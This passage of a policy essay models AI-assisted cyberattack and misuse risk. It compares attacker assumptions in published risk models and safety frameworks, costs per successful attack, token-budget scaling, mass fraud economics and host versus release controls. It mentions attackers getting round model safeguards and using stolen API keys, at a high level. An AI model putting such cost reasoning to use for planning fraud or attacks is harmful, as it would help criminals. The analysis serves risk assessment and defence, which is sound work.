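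Nobody tested that last claim on the same targets, but the broader point about ordinary hacking is sound. Many companies leave known weaknesses unrepaired, and an attacker does not need a frontier model to find them. But the debate still mattered in June for the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming. A month later, Kimi K3 was stronger than any earlier open-weight model in the institutes' tests, yet it achieved code execution on none of the 41 browser flaws. Defenders with access to better closed models still had a real advantage, which GLM-5.3 reduced in August and K3.1 Pro reduced further in November.

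Uren wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That world has not arrived. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090, one of the largest gaming GPUs, has 32 gigabytes of memory. If Epoch AI's estimate of a year or less applies to hacking, a model that fits on such a card would match Mythos 5 by about June 2027. Puri found that the size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, shrinking 1,400 gigabytes to 32 would take about twenty months from the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, or until the summer of 2028. Both trends come from general benchmarks, and Puri's comes from fairly low scores, so either date could be wrong by a year or more.

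## Whether risk models assume realistic adoption

The harm an ability could do depends on when it becomes affordable, how many people want to misuse it, how many of them can get a model to comply, and how often they try. Risk models estimate these factors, but the published ones often describe the attacker loosely, and some leave out access altogether.

### What published models assume about attackers

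*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built for the nonprofit SaferAI. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. The attackers range from an amateur with up to $1,000 for an operation, through a crime group of about ten people with $1 million, to the best hacking units of leading states. Security experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for one of the nine models, and a language model simulated the experts for the other eight.

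The researchers assume that attackers have "complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities", either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. They note that the calculation could include the probability of getting such access, but they left it out because even the best closed models remained vulnerable to tricks, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. That is fair for a determined group, but they also assume full access for an amateur with $1,000, although forum users had been complaining since late 2024 that such tricks stopped working within days.

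The calculation also leaves out the price of the AI model. The estimates depend on which hacking puzzles a model can solve, so two models that solve the same puzzles get the same risk estimate, even if one costs $85 a run and the other $1.19.

Leaving out the price of AI makes little difference in the one example that Murray and colleagues work through in full, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else supplies, and narrow these down by skill, target and method to about ten groups. Each group attempts about 200 attacks a year without AI, and about one in ten works, which gives 200 successful attacks a year across all the groups. The calculation lists "No limit" for how far cost restricts the number of attempts, and an AI bill would hardly change that. If every attempt needed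 a run at $85, a group would spend $17,000 a year, while the paper cites running costs of at least $100,000 a month for some ransomware groups.

The experts thought other limits mattered more. LockBit, a large ransomware supplier, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI does not reduce. Some experts also doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, since more attacks could draw police attention. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

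The models also assume that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, so they leave out improvements in defence. Professional criminals may adopt AI that quickly, but Hadley doubts that terrorist groups are unusually quick to adopt new technology.

AI developers also make assumptions about attackers in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers from twelve of these frameworks. The table compares some of these descriptions with the two research models. The developers' entries cover only the passages that Zhang quotes.

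| Source | Attacker | Budget | Route to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Nine types, from amateurs to leading states | $1,000 to $1 million for criminals | "complete access" |
| Wallace and colleagues | Technically skilled, with good infrastructure | Seven figures for GPU time | A private copy of the released weights |
| Magic, on hacking | "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" | $1 million in compute over three months | None stated |
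| Amazon, on hacking | "a moderately skilled actor" | None stated | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, on weapons of mass destruction | "low to medium resourced actors" | No figure | None stated |
| Meta, on weapons of mass destruction | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | No figure | None stated |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Magic, a small American developer, is the only one of the twelve to give a dollar figure, $1 million. That would buy nearly 12,000 runs at $85 each, and is far more than a single attack needs or most terrorists spend. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The other developers use words such as "well-resourced" without defining them, so two companies could test for the same danger with very different attackers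 in mind. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no description of attackers.

Zhang proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing a model, with four or five levels for each. The lowest level of technical skill covers people who use a model through an existing interface, and the next covers those who run a copy themselves. The infrastructure levels separate equipment the attacker controls from equipment somebody else can withdraw. These distinctions come close to the difference between hosted access and self-hosting. However, all six attributes describe what an attacker can do, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how many such people want to do it.

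### A simple adoption model

Expected misuse can be written as a sum over groups of attackers:

expected successes = sum over groups of (number willing × share with working access × attempts each can afford × chance of success per attempt)

Working access means access, by any route, to a model that will do the task. The number of attempts depends on money, staff time and the supply of targets. When money is the only limit, the last two terms reduce to the attacker's budget divided by the cost per success.

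In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If one run in ten completed the attack, an illustrative rate, each success would cost $850 on average. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. At that wage, the model would be cheaper if it succeeded more than about 4% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the model because the simulation starts after the attacker has entered the network, and a real attacker would also have to pay for that step.

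At $850 per success, an amateur with $1,000 could afford one success, a crew with $10,000 about 12, and a group with $1 million about 1,200. Ten thousand successes would cost $8.5 million. Token prices therefore hardly limit a single attack but do limit attacks by the thousand.

A model that never succeeds has no finite cost per success, however cheap its tokens are. Irregular gave GLM-5.2 a set of long attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in before failing. A skilled hacker might still use that progress to finish the attack by hand, but an amateur who depended on the model would be left with a failed attack. However, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

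Low token prices can also be a poor guide to cost when the model does sometimes succeed. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested language models on controlling robots. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three Claude models compared, but it succeeded in only 24% of attempts and took about four times as many steps as Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 75%. Each success cost $93.30 with Sonnet and $11.20 with Fable. But in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a test of cyber threat intelligence work, the two best open-weight models scored as well as or better than the two strongest closed ones when given enough turns to finish, and one of them cost less than a tenth as much. So the cost per success has to be measured for each kind of task.

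### What a bigger token budget buys

An attacker can choose how much to spend on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with Irregular, in which models had far more tokens than usual. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Even at the higher budget, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

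In an AISI example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run uses its full budget at the Opus price of $0.85 per million tokens, a success costs $34 with short runs and about $142 with long ones. An attacker who doesn't care which attacks succeed would do better with many short runs. But long runs also solve some harder tasks that short runs never solve, so an attacker who wants one particular target may have to pay for a long run.

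Extending a run eventually becomes a poor use of money. At the pace in AISI's example, raising the success rate from 30% to 50% would take about 650 million tokens, or $550. Two runs of 50 million tokens each would give a 51% chance of at least one success for $85, if they were independent. AISI found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

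AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. No model that AISI tested completed the 20-hour network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task they could complete reliably from about 2 hours to 14. At the Opus price, the larger budget adds about $40 to the cost of one attempt, which almost anyone could pay, and about $400,000 to the cost of 10,000 attempts.

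AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same steady gains on simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, with no sign of a plateau. A cheap model can sometimes make up for lower quality by taking more actions. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models stopped solving new hacking puzzles after about 50 actions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving them after 800. Spending more did not reliably help on the paper's defensive tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored best and cost less than some other models. If that pattern holds more widely, cheaper tokens will help attackers more than defenders.

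Larger token budgets helped less in other tests. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles. AISI also found that every model's results leveled off on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works, and that newer models make better use of extra tokens.

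These results matter for any risk model that relies on benchmark scores, because scores depend partly on how many tokens the testers allowed. Murray and colleagues take published Cybench scores as evidence of what attackers can do, so a low token limit in the original tests would also lower their estimate of harm. Scores can also go out of date quickly. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest short-form tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. At the same price per run, a rise in the success rate from 10% to nearly 100% cuts the cost per success about tenfold.

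### Counting too many users, and too few

The table applies the adoption model to three groups of hackers. Each run costs $85, and one in ten succeeds. The budgets come from Murray and colleagues, on the generous assumption that amateurs and small crews spend everything on tokens. The numbers of willing groups and the shares with access are invented, so only the differences between the rows matter.

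| | Lone amateurs | Small crews | Large crime groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing groups | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 1,210 |
| Budget for each | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | |
| Attempts by each in a year | 12 | 118 | 200, because staff time runs out first | |
| Successes if everyone has working access | 1,200 | 2,360 | 200 | 3,760 |
| Successes if only self-hosters have access (1%, 5% and 50% of groups) | 12 | 118 | 100 | 230 |
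| Successes if every route counts (30%, 60% and 90% of groups) | 360 | 1,416 | 180 | 1,956 |

A forecaster who assumes that release means use gets 3,760 successes, nearly twice as many as in the last row. The error would be larger if the forecaster also used download counts as the number of willing groups. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), an early paper on pandemic risks, shows how easily these steps can be confused. It studied what a malicious user could learn once nobody can enforce a model's safeguards. The results are evidence about whether the model would help, but not about how widespread access would be.

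A forecaster who counts only people able to run a large model privately gets 230 successes, about an eighth of the last row. This error is more serious here because it leaves out nearly all the amateurs and small crews, who can buy tokens from a host or use stolen keys, as most of the documented hackers did. The figures for large crime groups change least between the rows because these groups have the money and staff to get access, so assuming complete access is close to right for them.

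These totals don't measure the marginal risk of releasing a particular model, because some attackers would have had working access anyway. Suppose half the small crews could already get what they needed from closed models or older open-weight ones, and a new release raised the share to 60%. The release would then account for only 236 of the 1,416 successes by small crews. Estimating that increase requires knowing how many attackers currently fail to get help, which is hard to learn from companies' reports of the misuse they catch.

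### Mass fraud and single attacks

Token prices matter most for crimes that depend on volume. Suppose a fraudster sends messages that each take 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At list prices, each message costs about $0.0036 to write with GLM-5.2 and $0.028 with Claude Fable 5.2. If one message in 100,000 brings in $500, the average message earns $0.005. Before the costs of sending messages and collecting money, the fraud is profitable with GLM-5.2 but loses money with Fable 5.2. Lower prices can therefore lead to campaigns that nobody would have run before, and the same reasoning applies to automated hacking of many small targets. A fraudster with stolen API keys pays nothing for tokens, so the volume depends on how long the keys last.

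A rare attack with a biological or chemical weapon works differently, because one success may be enough. Zhang describes a hypothetical attacker, a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, several months to prepare and less than $1,000. UK AISI estimates that a hundred million tokens of GLM-5.2 would cost about $46, which is within that budget. Such a person would find it harder to get materials, gain practical skill and stay hidden. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

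*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that access to information is only one step towards harm, because someone must also physically test and release a biological agent. It also concluded that the models of the time added little to what people could find on the internet. Later evidence has made that second conclusion out of date. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biology training performed at or above expert level when they used AI models. Zhang reports that they were about four times as accurate as novices with only an internet search. The tasks were done on a computer, so the study does not show that the novices could have done the laboratory work. The researchers also gave participants the models, so the study does not show how many people would find a working model themselves.

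Cost per success is also a poor measure for someone who has only one chance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at about $0.13, but two other models cost less per task solved in all 20 attempts. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ranked eighth on cost per success. A fraudster can ignore failures and choose Sol, but someone planning a single attack would want a more reliable model, and the extra cost would be trivial.

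### When worst-case planning can ignore adoption

Many people who work on catastrophic risks would reply that average adoption doesn't matter if one capable group could kill thousands of people, even though most criminals are lazy, short of money or content with ChatGPT. Before releasing weights, a developer should ask what the most dangerous plausible user could do, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

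The reply is sound if a single success would be disastrous, at least one willing group has the skill and materials to get close, and that group would obtain a working model whatever its cost. In the adoption model, the group's access share is then close to 100%, and adding thousands of less capable users barely changes the danger. Preparing for such a group before anyone has identified it also makes sense, just as engineers design dams for floods that nobody has yet seen.

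Adoption matters when the danger comes from many groups that are each unlikely to succeed. Suppose a hundred groups would each attempt an attack, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success if they had a working model and no chance otherwise. If all of them had access, the chance of at least one success would be about 9.5%. If half had access, it would be about 4.9%, and if a tenth did, about 1%. Halving access nearly halves the risk, even though one success is enough to cause the harm. A worst-case plan that assumed universal access would leave out most of the benefit of screening customers.

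The reply also does not settle how much risk a particular release adds. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed a well-funded attacker, and Wallace and colleagues compared the result with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, another model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they judged the added risk to be minimal. This method combines a worst-case attacker with a realistic account of what the attacker could already use. Its weakness is that each release in a series could add a little risk, so the total could grow a great deal without any single release looking important.

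Worst-case reasoning is a poor basis for estimating fraud or ordinary hacking. An estimate of next year's losses would be far too high if it assumed that every criminal had the budget and skill of the best group. A company deciding how many staff it needs to handle phishing needs to know how many messages are likely, which depends on prices, refusals and how easy it is to get access.

### Controls on hosts and controls on release

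In the model, checks by hosts mainly lower the share of attackers with working access, though they also raise the cost of an attempt when attackers lose prepaid accounts. Suppose stricter checks cut the share with working access from 30% to 10% for amateurs, from 60% to 30% for small crews, and from 90% to 80% for large crime groups. Total successes would fall from 1,956 to 988. Most of the reduction would come from small crews, while large crime groups would lose only about a tenth of their successes. Host controls therefore work best against harms that need volume, where users are also easiest to detect.

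Host controls would prevent fewer attacks if only some hosts took part or if attackers switched to stolen API keys, so developers of closed models and key owners would also have to act. A forecast that assumed everyone ran a private copy would leave out the benefit of host controls, which could halve the number of attacks in this example.

Host controls offer much less protection against a determined group planning one attack. Such a group needs few tokens, so it could briefly use a careless host or rent a server for a day. Controls on release can still affect it because they apply before a private copy exists. A developer can keep dangerous material out of training, delay publishing the weights, or not publish them. The case for these measures is strongest when no comparable model is already available.

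These controls work best when they apply to both the developers and the distributors of a model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. Once a model's weights are public, controls on release come too late, and the remaining options are screening customers at the hosts, protecting keys and restricting the materials an attacker would need.
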